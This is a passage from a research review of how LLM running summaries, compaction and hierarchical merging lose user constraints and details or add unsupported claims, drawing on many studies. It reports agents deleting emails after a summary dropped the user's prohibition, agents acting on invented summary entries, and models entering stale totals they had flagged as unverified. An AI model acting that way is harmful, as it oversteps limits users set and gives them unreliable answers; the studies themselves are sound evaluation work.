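The constraint survived compaction in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those (8 percent). It deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary lost the constraint (about 37 percent). Omitting the constraint therefore made a violation much more likely, but most agents without it still did no harm. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, violations fell from 30 sessions to 13.

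Wang and colleagues then measured the loss on a larger scale. They wrote 15 constraints, each stating that it applied for the rest of the session, and added each one to the first user message of 150 histories. The histories were about 100,000 tokens long and came from chats, agents using tools and long research tasks. After one compaction, they used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to judge whether the summary still contained the constraint.

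On average, the methods that Wang and colleagues tested kept 17 percent of the constraints, but results varied widely. Keeping only the five latest turns preserved practically none, as expected, since the instructions came at the very start. GPT-5.4-mini, tested on histories of 220,000 tokens, kept 98 percent in its best setting and 6.7 percent in its worst. Every method did worst on the chats. Those histories join about 128 unrelated conversations on average, and a summariser could reasonably treat an instruction from the first conversation as no longer relevant, even though it was worded to apply to the rest of the session.

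In a further test without this artificial setup, Wang and colleagues collected 126 constraints that people had written in real GitHub issues, along with the histories of the coding agents that worked on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6 percent of the constraints.

In the tool-using setting, retention reached about 90 percent with histories of 10,000 tokens but fell substantially as the histories grew to 100,000. The summaries stayed about the same length, so the longest histories were compressed roughly ten times as much. Naming constraints in the prompt improved retention, but it still stayed below 40 percent on the chats.

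### Whether exact details go first

Zahn and Chana state that compression discards numbers, edge cases, exceptions and fine distinctions first and keeps the broad patterns. The claim is plausible, and the constructed pump summary fits it, but their experiments do not test it. Showing that numbers disappear before names, for instance, requires a source text that contains both and a count of how many of each remain in the summary.

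The drug facts are all of one kind. Each question gives the codes of a compound and its target and asks for the value, so the test shows whether the codes and value survived together but can't show which a model drops first. The 20 project decisions are more varied, but the published percentages combine them. The decisions missing after three rounds included a number (the retry limit), a person's name (the project contact), a place (the region for deployment) and a prohibition (the Redis veto). All 20 were exceptions to a default, and without ordinary decisions for comparison, the results can't show whether being an exception made them more likely to be lost.

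Zhu and colleagues' questions ask for names and numbers, including a library membership number and the numerical identifier of a software component, which are the details most like the product codes in a technical report. But the loss figures do not separate these numbers from the names of restaurants, brands and hospitals. The instructions to the summariser mention dates, but none of the answers to the questions are dates. There is strong evidence that summaries lose many conditions, although Wang and colleagues do not compare conditions with plain facts from the same history.

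None of these experiments with language models therefore establishes an order in which numbers, codes, names, dates, conditions and exceptions disappear. There is better evidence on whether repeating a detail helps it survive. In the histories of Zhu and colleagues, some facts about the user, such as the coworking space, took 24 values over 50 sessions, while others never changed. Summaries that kept the latest session word for word tended to hold the current value of the changing facts and lose the unchanging ones, which the user had stated only once. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in the software histories, where keeping only the latest five turns preserved 17.5 percent of the constraints because some agents had restated them while working.

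Exact details seem to be easily lost, perhaps because they are seldom repeated. A report repeats its subject and main finding many times but may give a part number only once, in a table. The part number could then disappear from the summary because it is rare in the text, not because it is a number. To separate the two explanations, a test would have to repeat some numbers in the source text and not others.

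The summariser's instructions probably also affect which details disappear. Wang and colleagues note that compaction prompts prioritise goals, the state of the work and next steps, and constraints don't fit any of these categories. In the paper-reading test, the summariser was asked for what helps understanding and reasoning, which favours methods over measurements.

### A comparison with human summarisers

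People who summarise one another's summaries lose more than small details. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019) recruited online workers to shorten the abstracts of 16 *New England Journal of Medicine* papers. The first worker cut an abstract from about 2,000 characters to 1,000, the next cut that version to 500, and others continued to 250, 125 and finally 64. The five rewrites compressed the abstract 31-fold, about the same ratio as the last round of project decisions. Each abstract went through eight such chains.

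The experiment also has a control, which the project decisions lacked, in which other workers summarised the original abstract directly at every length. A direct summary loses information only because it is short, so any further loss in the chains comes from summarising summaries. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues listed the facts in each abstract by category, such as the participants' ages, the sample size, the duration and the conclusion. They then marked each fact in each summary as complete, present in essence, missing or contradicted.

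The conclusion suffered most. At the same length, the chains represented it correctly about 25 percentage points less often than the direct summaries did. Passing the text on can do little further damage to sample sizes, because a 64-character summary has hardly any room for one even when its writer saw the original. The result therefore does not mean that sample sizes survive better than conclusions. A conclusion usually fits, but it is easy to distort. One abstract in the study reported that coffee drinking was associated with lower mortality among non-smokers, and a worker who omits "among non-smokers" changes the finding.

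Unlike a model updating a running summary, each worker in the human chains only shortened a text and never had to make room for a new chunk, so the experiment measures damage from rewriting without competition for space. When the intermediate summaries were good, later ones were less distorted than direct summaries of the same length, apparently because an earlier worker had already separated the essential points from the rest. Summaries that kept more of the original key phrases also distorted the meaning less than those that paraphrased.

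## How unsupported statements get in and stay in

A model can introduce an unsupported statement just by deleting words. For example, a summary of the coffee study that leaves out "among non-smokers" extends the finding to smokers, which the study did not support.

### Five routes into the summary

When a text doesn't address a point, a model may fill the gap with what is usual, as with the safety claim in the pump example. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) reports real cases in the summaries that an agent's model writes during compaction. In five failed runs, the summary included an instruction to report a result, although the task didn't require one, and the agent submitted one. The model probably added the instruction because many tasks do end with a report.

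Unsupported statements can also get in when a model confuses two similar items. Zhu and colleagues give the example of an assistant with several clients that retrieves the wrong client's budget. Their results suggest that these mix-ups become more common as similar material accumulates. They tested a system that stores every conversation word for word and searches the store for each question. It loses nothing, and the facts in question never change, but accuracy on those facts still fell by 37 percentage points between sessions 8 and 50 with both gpt-4o-mini and gpt-6-luna. With gpt-4o-mini, the replies increasingly gave a value belonging to another owner. Rewritten summaries showed a similar decline. Even when the right name or number was still in the summary, accuracy fell by 15 to 47 points, depending on the model.

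A detail can also stay in the text but become attached to the wrong thing. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, translate a news item into Thai and back 100 times. The original reported a fine for a lorry driver whose load of slabs fell off and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds, a bus had received a $50,000 fine. After 50, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation, and after 100, the compensation went to a small car. The figure 50,000 remained in every round, but it changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation. A program that searched the final text for the number would count it as preserved.

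Dropping a qualifier makes a statement stronger or broader. In one task that Min and Chen examined, a user asked an agent to reply to a friend, Leslie, with movie titles "as per their request". The summary left out that phrase and described the task as sending Leslie the comma-separated movie list. The agent then sent every title in the user's note, including those Leslie had not asked for.

In the last route, the model records its own inference as fact. Another user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The log had a yes or no for each habit, so the right change was to set meditation to "no". The summarising model instead recorded a decision to leave meditation out. The agent deleted the meditation line, and the task failed in two of three runs.

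*Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) describes a more elaborate case in mem0, a tool that extracts separate facts from conversations. The conversation contained a shopping calculation with a planted error, and mem0 invented a pen count that made the figures consistent. On average, its memories held 38 numbers that had never appeared in the conversation, though some were correct calculations. LangChain's running-summary tool, using the same small model on the same conversations, added no new numbers but dropped many of the original prices and quantities.

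None of these studies measures how often each route occurs, and the routes can overlap. The habit-log error, for example, is both an inference and a misreading of a condition.

### Which parts of a summary lack a source

Min and Chen counted unsupported entries in 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote with a compaction prompt while working through tasks in simulated apps. The prompt comes from OpenClaw, a widely used agent system, and asks for short entries under fixed headings. Jev, a second model that returns a probability instead of text, then estimated how likely each entry was to contain information from the apps' outputs or the previous summary. Min and Chen counted an entry as unsupported if the probability was below one half.

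| Heading in the summary | Entries | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |
| All | 26,881 | 17.9% |

Summaries easily lose exact identifiers, but the model made them up less often than any other type of entry. To-dos and pending requests were only 15 percent of all entries but about 61 percent of the unsupported ones.

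The percentages are upper bounds. Jev tends to reject entries that do have a source, and when checked against annotated labels, it recognised only 64.2 percent of the supported ones. The user's instruction also did not count as a source, because it stays in the agent's input after compaction. An accurate restatement of what the user wanted could therefore count as unsupported, which must explain part of the 86.1 percent. Such an entry would be supported under this report's definition, because the instruction is part of the text being summarised.

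Much of this material is requested in the prompts. Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from agent systems, and 21 of them include a request for decisions or next steps. App outputs don't state what the agent should do next, so the model has to infer it. People who summarise a report seldom ask for a to-do list, so the figures for identifiers and constraints are a better guide for them.

Unsupported entries can still be correct. In Min and Chen's check, 90.6 percent of them were, nearly the same share as for supported entries (92.2 percent).

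Still, agents act on what the summary contains. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 of them the action carried out a specific summary entry. Of those 29 entries, 22 had no support in any earlier output, 3 contradicted an output, and 4 were supported. In 15 runs, the entry restated the user's task with a changed meaning, as with the movie list. The agent's input still contained the original instruction in these runs, but the agent followed the summary's version.

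The 29 failures are weaker evidence than they look. They come from few tasks, and counting each scenario and type of failure only once gives 15 of 19. LLM annotators made the judgements. An agent also takes many of its actions from its to-do list, and Jev found most to-dos unsupported whether or not the run failed. One would therefore expect unsupported entries to be behind a high share of the failures even if they were no more harmful than other entries. The habit-log task gives more direct evidence, because Min and Chen also ran it with the invented decision deleted from the summary. The agent succeeded in all three of those runs, but in only one of the three with the decision left in, so the entry made the error more likely but not certain.

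### The next update reads the summary as source text

The previous summary doesn't show which sentences came from the document and which the model made up in an earlier update. An instruction to preserve the existing summary applies equally to both, which is how the pump example's safety claim could survive update 4. A later chunk could expose the error by contradicting it, but this is rare because authors seldom deny claims they never made.

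In the agent summaries, inventions mostly did not pile up. Min and Chen followed the unsupported entries under "decisions" and "open to-dos", which they call reasoning entries. Only 20.5 percent of these reappeared in the next summary, and 5.3 percent were there three summaries later. Yet the average summary had about four of them, whether it was the first (4.3), the second (3.9) or a later one (3.8), so many were new each time.

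The count stays steady partly because of how entries are labelled. An invention copied from the previous summary has that summary as its source, so it should no longer count as unsupported. The separate figures for reappearance suggest that few entries escape the count this way. They also show that inventions disappear at different rates. If each had a 20.5 percent chance of being kept in each rewrite, fewer than 1 percent would remain after three rewrites, so a small group must last much longer than the rest.

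To-dos also become obsolete once they are done. After the agent sends a message, there is good reason to delete the entry about sending it. A false statement about a pump doesn't become obsolete in this way, so invented facts in document summaries may last longer than these figures suggest. None of these studies measured that directly.

In Kwon's experiment with a running total, an early error persisted through most later steps. At each step, a model learned of one more purchase and stated the total so far. After each step, its only record was a note of at most 200 characters that kept the latest total and dropped the individual purchases. Kwon planted a wrong subtotal at the first step. In chains of eight steps, Llama 3.1 8B gave a wrong total at 7.3 steps on average, and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 7.0. Without the planted error, neither model made mistakes, so repeated compression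 did not create errors by itself.

With this design, an error is almost certain to persist because each new total builds on the old one. A running summary has the same weakness when it includes a figure the model must update, such as a cumulative cost or the number of patients enrolled in a trial. An isolated false sentence would do less damage because nothing else depends on it.

### Why rewarding usefulness permits invention

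One way to improve a summariser is to train it with a reward for summaries that help a reader answer questions. Jeong and colleagues argue in a lemma that this reward alone leaves room for fabrication. Let Hₜ again be everything the model has read, and Y the answers that matter. Suppose that the summary Sₜ has two parts. Part A contains what the model took from the text. Part B is filler that the model makes up after writing A, using nothing further from the text. Then:

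I(Y; Sₜ) = I(Y; A) and I(Hₜ; Sₜ) = I(Hₜ; A)

The first equation implies that the filler doesn't change what the summary reveals about the answers, so the reward is the same with or without it. The second implies that the filler carries no information about the source beyond what A already provides. In the pump example, a summary that correctly reports which pump leaked would get the same reward with or without the safety claim, if no question concerned safety.

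Unsupported statements need spare room in the summary's token budget, and there is usually plenty. The answers to five questions with four options each carry at most 10 bits, while 500 tokens can carry thousands. A summariser that does not know the questions needs far more than 10 bits to prepare for them, but it can still have space left over. Jeong and colleagues expect it to fill that space with fluent, plausible text, because the kind of training they use keeps a model close to its original writing habits.

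The lemma shows only that the reward does not rule out fabrication, not that training will cause it. It also assumes an ideal reader who cannot be misled by the filler. A real reader may believe a false sentence and answer wrongly, in which case the fabrication lowers a reward based on usefulness.

Jeong and colleagues trained one summariser for usefulness alone and another with an added reward for staying close to its inputs. They used scientific papers and conversations. GPT-4.1 split each final summary into atomic claims and classed each as supported by the source, contradicted by it, or neither.

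| How the summariser was made | Papers: supported | Papers: contradicted | Conversations: supported | Conversations: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 98.04% | 0.50% | 84.38% | 11.04% |
| Imitation of good summaries | 75.01% | 11.62% | 83.68% | 9.00% |
| Reward for usefulness | 98.39% | 0.56% | 89.77% | 6.48% |
| Reward for usefulness and grounding | 97.48% | 1.06% | 91.75% | 4.27% |

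The loophole exists, but the trained summarisers made little use of it. On conversations, removing the grounding reward raised contradictions from 4.27 to 6.48 percent, which fits the lemma. But training for usefulness alone still produced fewer contradictions there than ordinary prompting did, and on papers it produced slightly fewer than training with both rewards.

The imitation-trained summariser did far worse on papers. Its summaries averaged about 28 claims, of which more than three contradicted the paper and nearly four others had no clear basis in it. Jeong and colleagues attribute this to errors compounding over 25 updates, because a model trained on good summaries must in practice continue from its own flawed ones. This is plausible, but they graded only the final summaries, which can't show errors accumulating. The number of updates also can't be the whole cause, because the prompted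 model made the same number and only 0.5 percent of the claims in its final summaries contradicted the paper.

Question answering did not reveal the problem. The imitation-trained summariser contradicted its source more than twenty times as often as the prompted one, yet its summaries scored higher on the multiple-choice test, at 38.8 percent against 31.3 percent.

The gap between papers and conversations under ordinary prompting, 0.50 against 11.04 percent, probably reflects the kind of summary requested. The model condensed what the papers stated, but for conversations it filled in a form with ten fields about the user, including goals, preferences, constraints and mood. People seldom state their mood or their full goals, so the model had to infer them, and an empty field encourages guessing. A summary of meeting minutes that must list each participant's position might have error rates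 closer to those of the conversations, even though minutes, like papers, are documents.

### Rewriting with nothing new to read

The lorry example comes from a study that isolates the effect of rewording, because its models never received new material and had no length limit.

Mohamed and colleagues took 450 passages of 100 to 200 words from news articles, film scripts and book summaries. Small models (seven to nine billion parameters) translated each passage from English into another language and back 100 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the individual claims in each new English version against the original. Translation through French, German or Dutch caused little damage, while Thai caused the most. When two models passed the text through both French and Thai in every round, almost all the damage happened in the first ten rounds. The original supported only about 6 percent of the claims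 by then, and 4 percent after 100 rounds.

The study's smaller test on rephrasing is closer to summarising, because translation brings its own errors. The models had to rephrase 30 news articles 100 times while preserving the full meaning. Accuracy declined more steadily than in translation and was still falling at the end. The instruction to keep the meaning did not prevent drift in these models. Larger current models would probably drift more slowly, but the study did not test any.

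The rate of drift also depended on temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. In translation through French, accuracy fell slightly over the first two rounds and then levelled off at a temperature near zero, but kept falling at a temperature of 1. Near zero, the model apparently reaches a wording that it reproduces each time. A running summary has less chance to settle in this way, because each update adds a new chunk that gives the model a reason to rewrite. A stricter prompt, which told the model not to add, omit or modify any detail, also preserved more of the original.

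### When a missing detail becomes an invented answer

A model that needs a detail missing from its summary can say so or supply something else. In Zahn and Chana's drug-measurement test, Claude declined to answer any of the twelve questions whose answers it had lost. This is reassuring, but with only twelve questions, the result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 22 percent. Declining was also easy, because each question was a direct request for one value, Claude was free to say it did not know, and the compound was invented, so there was no usual binding strength to fall back on. Wrong answers appeared in other tests that changed these conditions.

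Kwon changed what the memory contains. In one problem, a shopper buys 7 notebooks at $4 each and 9 pens at $2 each, for a total of $46. A planted remark gives the pens subtotal as $27, and the model arrives at $55. A template then produces a memory that keeps the $55 total but drops the prices and quantities. In a new session, the model sees only this memory. A user points out that the pens subtotal is wrong and asks for a recheck. The memory lacks the information needed to work out $46, so the right response is to decline.

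Grok 4.3 and Llama 3.1 8B each declined to answer in all 96 trials when their memory was empty. When memory held an outdated total, Grok repeated it in 57 percent of trials. Llama gave a wrong number in 17 percent, and more than half of those were the outdated total. These two models and the DeepSeek and Qwen models, out of eight tested, gave more wrong answers with outdated memory than with empty memory. The four models from OpenAI and Anthropic declined in both cases. Size does not explain the difference, because the small gpt-4o-mini also declined.

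Kwon then changed how six of the models had to answer. In one version, they filled in a field that accepted either a number or "INSUFFICIENT", and in another, the field required a number.

| Model | Wrong answer, free text | Wrong answer, field with a way to decline | Stale value, number required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 48% | 49% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57% | 0% | 100% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 81% |
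| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 85% |

Models that had never repeated the stale total in free text did so in 72 to 100 percent of trials once they had to enter a number. They had avoided it earlier because they could decline to answer. With an empty memory, the models entered arbitrary wrong numbers, none of which matched the stale total, though Sonnet still refused in half the trials. A stale value is worse in one respect, because every program that reads the summary will tend to make the same mistake, and their agreement can look like confirmation.

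A model may recognise the problem and still make the error. Kwon repeated the test with booking times from real customer-service dialogues. Opus flagged the remembered time as unverified in every case but still entered it on the answer line in 49 percent of cases. A program that reads only the time from that line drops the qualifier and treats the time as confirmed.

Kwon's main tests use templates that always discard the evidence and keep the wrong conclusion, which is harsher than many real summaries. In a more natural test, Llama 3.1 8B summarised sessions of about 25 turns with an ordinary instruction to summarise. The sessions mixed a rule that determined the right amount of money with names, places and small talk. At the tightest summary budgets, the summaries tended to keep the small talk and the wrong amount and lose the rule. When gpt-4o-mini answered from these summaries, it repeated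 the wrong amount in up to 39 percent of trials, but never with an empty memory. The same model had always declined in the free-text arithmetic test, so a model's caution in one setting doesn't reliably predict its caution in another.

Jeong and colleagues found that summaries did less harm in ordinary conversation. On a ten-point scale of user satisfaction, an assistant using a running summary from ordinary prompting scored 0.09 points lower than one with no summary. With summaries from a model trained only on the final accuracy of its notes, it scored 0.30 points lower. With or without a summary, the assistant could always see the latest exchange, which limited how much a summary could help.

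People also often need a lost detail without asking for it directly. Zhu and colleagues turned their direct questions into tasks, such as drafting an email to "my gym", which depends on a name the user mentioned long before. Accuracy fell across the memory systems they tested. Most failed replies looked complete but contained a placeholder, left out the value or used another item's value. Only a minority asked the user for the information.

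The project decisions lost in Zahn and Chana's other test carry a similar risk, because the work could continue without anyone asking about them. They report that the model confidently used defaults, such as a response-time limit of 100 milliseconds where the client had agreed to 73. They counted how many decisions disappeared, but not how often the later work used a default instead.

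## Running summaries compared with merged and single-pass summaries

Repeated rewriting causes many of the errors described so far. Hierarchical merging involves much less rewriting, and a model that reads the whole document in a single pass writes its summary only once. The designs also differ in how much of the document the model has in context when it selects what to keep.

### Rewrites and context in each design

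Suppose that a document has n chunks and that a fact appears only in chunk k.

| Design | Later rewrites of the fact | With 93 chunks | What the model has when it reads a chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running summary | n − k | 92 for the first chunk, none for the last | The chunk and a summary of everything before it |
| Hierarchical merging, m summaries at a time | About logₘ n | 7 if m = 2, 4 if m = 4 | The chunk alone |
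| Single pass | None | None | The whole document |

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026), a paper on condensing search results, gives similar counts. Merging N passages into M one pair at a time can rewrite a single passage N − M times, while merging all the pairs in parallel limits this to about log(N/M) times.

If each rewrite kept a fact with probability 0.95, a fact from the first of 93 chunks would have a 70 percent chance of surviving seven merges, but less than a 1 percent chance of surviving the 92 updates of a running summary. However, a merge usually loses more than an update, because the model has to drop or condense half the text to fit two full summaries into one of the same length. If half the facts disappeared at each merge, only 0.8 percent would survive all seven, which is no better than the running summary's rate for its first chunk. The final summaries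 also have the same length limit, so merging can't keep much more in total. The clearer advantage of merging is that facts from the first and last chapters go through about the same number of rewrites.

Merging also gives the model more chances to invent something. With 93 chunks, the model writes 93 summaries and then makes 92 pairwise merges, about twice as many calls as a running summary needs without compressions. According to *SPD-RAG* (2026), Ou and Lapata showed in 2025 that merging can amplify hallucinations and proposed bringing passages from the source back in.

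A model that reads each chunk separately can also miss connections between chunks. *ChunkRank* (2026) tested this by having Claude Haiku 4.5 answer questions about short documents, which it read either whole or in separate chunks. The results were nearly the same on two sets of mostly simple questions. But on questions that require combining facts from different places, the model scored 55.1 percent with the whole document and 34.6 percent with chunks.

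A running summary provides earlier context only if the model kept the right details. *ConvMem* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that kept running notes while looking for the answer to a question. It read the name Shirley Temple Black early on but could not connect her to the film *Kiss and Tell* much later, because it had overwritten the early note. The paper's own method, which merges notes in a tree, gave better answers than running notes did without special training. But it also reads every passage five times and passes the most relevant original passages to the final step, so the tree may not be the only reason for the improvement.

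### Coherence in summaries of 100 books

Chang and colleagues (2023) made the most detailed comparison of running and merged summaries. They used 100 books published within the previous year, so the models were unlikely to have seen summaries of them in training. GPT-4 summarised each book with both methods, using chunks of 4,096 tokens and a limit of 1,200 tokens per summary.

Four annotators with proofreading experience read the summaries without the books. They marked each confusing passage and wrote a question about it, such as who a "mysterious man" was. They made 1,193 annotations, 840 on running summaries and 353 on merged ones. When annotators checked passages that others had marked, they agreed that 79.7 percent were confusing. Chang and colleagues sorted the annotations into eight types.

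| Type of error | What confuses the reader | Running, per 100 sentences | Merged, per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | A person, object or place lacks an explanation | 7.30 | 3.71 |
| Event omission | An event lacks key details | 4.25 | 2.27 |
| Causal omission | A reason or motive is missing | 2.75 | 1.21 |
| Discontinuity | The story jumps in time or perspective | 2.23 | 1.56 |
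| Duplication | The same information appears twice | 2.12 | 1.18 |
| Salience | A detail has no bearing on the main plot | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| Inconsistency | Two statements contradict each other | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Language | The grammar or wording is unclear | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Across all error types, running summaries had about 22 errors per 100 sentences and merged summaries about 13, a ratio of 1.7. The raw counts differ by a larger factor, 2.4, apparently because the running summaries had more sentences. Merging did better on every error type except inconsistency, where the two were nearly equal.

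Chang and colleagues then automated the test by having GPT-4 check each sentence of a summary for the eight types of error. A summary's BooookScore is the percentage of its sentences with none of these errors. Annotators agreed with 78.2 percent of GPT-4's annotations, almost the same share as for human annotations. The following scores are for a budget of 900 tokens.

| Model | Chunk size in tokens | Running | Merged |
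|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 82.5 | 89.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 67.0 | 84.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2,048 | 64.5 | 81.5 |
| Claude 2 | 2,048 | 78.6 | 91.1 |
| Claude 2 | 88,000 | 90.9 | 90.3 |

A fifth model, the small LLaMA 2 7B, scored 72.4 with merging but could not maintain a running summary. It copied text from the chunks until it reached the length limit, then did not follow the instruction to compress. Chang and colleagues suggest that running summaries score lower because updating a summary is harder than merging summaries. Updating requires choosing what to add, what to discard and whether to reorganise the text.

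The results for Claude 2 support this explanation. With 88,000-token chunks, an average-length book needs two updates instead of 92, and the running summaries' score rose from 78.6 to 90.9. The merged summaries' score hardly changed.

However, the larger chunks did not make the summaries more complete. The average running summary shrank from 657 to 494 tokens, and Claude 2 left out important material from the beginning or middle of books. Its summary of *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of an Indian family in Uganda, omitted the first generation's entire story. BooookScore can't detect this kind of omission, but it gives a lower score to a summary that names a minor character without introducing them.

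The annotators also compared 100 pairs of GPT-4 summaries, each with one running and one merged summary. They preferred the running summary for detail in 83 percent of pairs and the merged one in 11 percent. They preferred the merged summary for structure, by 59 to 35 percent, and for logical consistency, by 53 to 38 percent. Overall, they preferred the merged summary by 54 to 44 percent, but with 100 pairs that difference could easily be due to chance. Some annotators chose the more detailed summary even though it was less coherent.

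None of these figures measures whether the summaries were true to the books. The annotators worked without the books, and the automatic score doesn't use them either. The safety claim in the pump example would therefore pass, because it is easy to understand. Chang and colleagues found factual errors with every method when they read the summaries of *A History of Burning*. Claude 2 named the wrong woman as one character's mother, and GPT-4 described the same character's parentage correctly in one place and incorrectly in another.

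### Which facts survive from a hundred documents

Pratapa and Mitamura (2025), in *Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization*, tested four open models on collections of roughly 75 to 190 documents. The collections came with reference summaries, which gave them something to compare the content of the models' summaries with. They cut inputs to 128,000 tokens to fit the context window. The models updated the running summary once per document. A fourth method, retrieval, picked the most relevant documents, up to 32,000 tokens, and summarised only those.

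A trained metric estimated how many atomic claims each summary shared with the reference. The table shows F1 scores, which combine recall and precision on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over the four models.

| Method | Synthetic news and conversations, with a question | Background to news events | Short news summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 32.1 | 13.6 | 30.0 |
| Retrieval | 34.2 | 13.9 | 29.5 |
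| Running summary | 19.2 | 10.3 | 24.7 |
| Hierarchical merging | 15.0 | 11.8 | 26.9 |

Single-pass summaries beat both running and merged summaries for every model on every dataset. Running summaries did better than merged ones on the first dataset but worse on the others.

The running summaries had often contained more of the important facts at an earlier stage. Pratapa and Mitamura found that the best intermediate version had much higher recall than either the final summary or the single-pass summary. Choosing the best of so many versions with hindsight exaggerates the difference, but the models had clearly included facts that they later dropped. In the outputs that Pratapa and Mitamura read, the models kept unimportant material from later documents at the expense of what they already had. Merged summaries instead became more abstract at each level and often lost names and numbers.

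Another test supports the idea that irrelevant material causes much of the loss in quality. When the first dataset contained only documents with points from the reference summary, average F1 rose from 19.2 to 26.6 for running summaries and from 15.0 to 26.4 for merged ones. The single pass gained less, rising from 32.1 to 36.7. Removing documents also reduced the number of rewrites, so the absence of irrelevant material may not explain the whole gain.

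One of the two authors also rated Llama 3.1 8B's summaries for 62 examples from this dataset, without knowing which method had produced each summary. Merged summaries were rated worst 44 times, running summaries 21 times, single-pass summaries 10 times, and retrieval summaries 4 times.

These results may not carry over to a novel or a long report, where later chapters depend on earlier ones. Separate news articles repeat one another and can often be understood alone, so a model gains little from a summary of the earlier articles.

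### Two tests on novels

*BookAsSumQA* (Miyazato, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions to test running and merged summaries of 30 public-domain books. For each book, a model wrote 14 summaries of at most 300 tokens, each focused on a genre such as romance or horror. GPT-4o-mini generated the questions from a network of relationships between the book's characters, events and ideas. A model then answered five questions per genre using the matching summary, and the score measured how many words its answers shared with the correct ones.

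With GPT-4o-mini as the summariser, merging scored slightly higher than running summaries (22.5 against 21.9), and the gap was almost the same with Llama 3.1 8B. The gap did not widen with the length of the book, as it should have if the number of rewrites were the main cause. It was 0.85 points for books under 20,000 words, 0.27 for those of around 100,000 words and 0.62 for those over 200,000.

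The test may not be sensitive enough to detect a difference. The answering model could have known these books from training, which would reduce the difference in scores between good and bad summaries. Miyazato and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they did not check their scores against human judgements.

Newer novels reduce the risk that a model already knows the story. In *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had models profile the main character of each of 126 novels from 2022 and 2023. Each profile covered the character's attributes, relationships, personality and role in events, in at most 1,200 words. Llama 3 70B rated from 1 to 5 how well each profile agreed with a reference profile based on a literary website's analyses. GPT-4 Turbo also used the models' profiles to answer multiple-choice questions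 about why the character had made certain decisions.

On all 126 novels, GPT-4 Turbo's merged profiles agreed slightly better with the references than its running profiles did (3.72 against 3.60). Its running profiles were better on events (3.58 against 3.36) and led to more correct answers about motives (57.8 against 53.7 percent). Yuan and colleagues conclude that running summaries represent events better because the model can revise its understanding as it reads, but only four of the nine models they tested, including GPT-4 Turbo, had higher event scores with running summaries.

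For the 47 novels short enough to fit into the context window, they added a single pass.

| Method, GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with the reference | Correct answers about motives |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 3.95 | 56.8% |
| Running summary | 3.62 | 61.1% |
| Hierarchical merging | 3.69 | 51.9% |

The single pass agreed best with the references in all four parts of the profile. The running profiles did better on the questions, but their lead over the single pass was only seven correct answers out of 162. The questions also leave a narrow range for distinguishing the methods, since on the full set GPT-4 Turbo answered 41 percent correctly without any profile and 63 percent with the reference profile.

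Some errors in the profiles came from stories written to mislead the reader. In *The Housemaid's Secret*, the heroine shoots a man she believes to be Douglas and later learns that he was someone else. The profile did not reflect this twist. A model that updates a running summary has to correct an old statement when a new chunk contradicts it. A model that merges summaries may have summarised the shooting and the revelation separately, and then has to reconcile the two accounts without the original text.

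### Newer models that read everything at once

Many current models can read a whole book in one call, but none of the 2026 studies compares all three designs on long documents with the year's leading models. The closest comparison uses conversations and small models. In *Don't Scroll Back*, Min and Song (2026) had models summarise the latest 1,024 tokens of a conversation. This excerpt often referred to people or decisions from much earlier. The models also received the previous 7,000 to 160,000 tokens of the conversation, either in full or as a summary of up to 1,024 tokens.

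The full history contained 84 percent of the earlier facts the models needed, compared with 36 percent for running summaries and 32 percent for merged summaries. Keeping only the 1,024 tokens before the latest part preserved 41 percent, more than either kind of summary. The summariser had no information about which facts the latest part would require.

Yet the full history led to worse final summaries. When the history was longer than 64,000 tokens, the models covered 13 percent of the important points in the latest part of the conversation, compared with 72 percent with a running summary. These models, such as Qwen3.5 4B, are far smaller than the leading ones, so the result is mainly evidence against giving a small model a very long input.

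Larger models also leave things out. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, gave GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the full text of 25 classics, the longest of them about 600,000 tokens. They compared the resulting summaries with ones that the same models wrote from memory. The judges usually found the summaries based on the text more complete, but for *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy* they nearly always preferred what Gemini wrote from memory. Some of Gemini's text-based summaries of *The Divine Comedy* stopped before the end of the story or left parts out, although it had room to write more. The judges were asked only which summary was more complete, so the results are little evidence of accuracy.

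Recently filed legal cases are a better test, because models can't know them from training. In *Gavel*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had 12 models summarise 100 cases, most from 2025, with documents totalling about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. They gave the models a checklist of 26 items in the prompt and used it to compare the models' summaries with experts' summaries. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had 55.3 percent recall and 66.6 percent precision. Both figures are relative to the expert's summary, so including a true detail that the expert left out lowers precision.

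Omission was the main problem for most models, and it got worse as cases got longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always gave the filing date correctly but missed nearly all details of settlements, which usually appear near the end of the documents and rarely come up again. The models left out some details because their summaries were short. On the longest cases, the experts wrote about 1,200 words, while most of the commercial models wrote 500 to 800.

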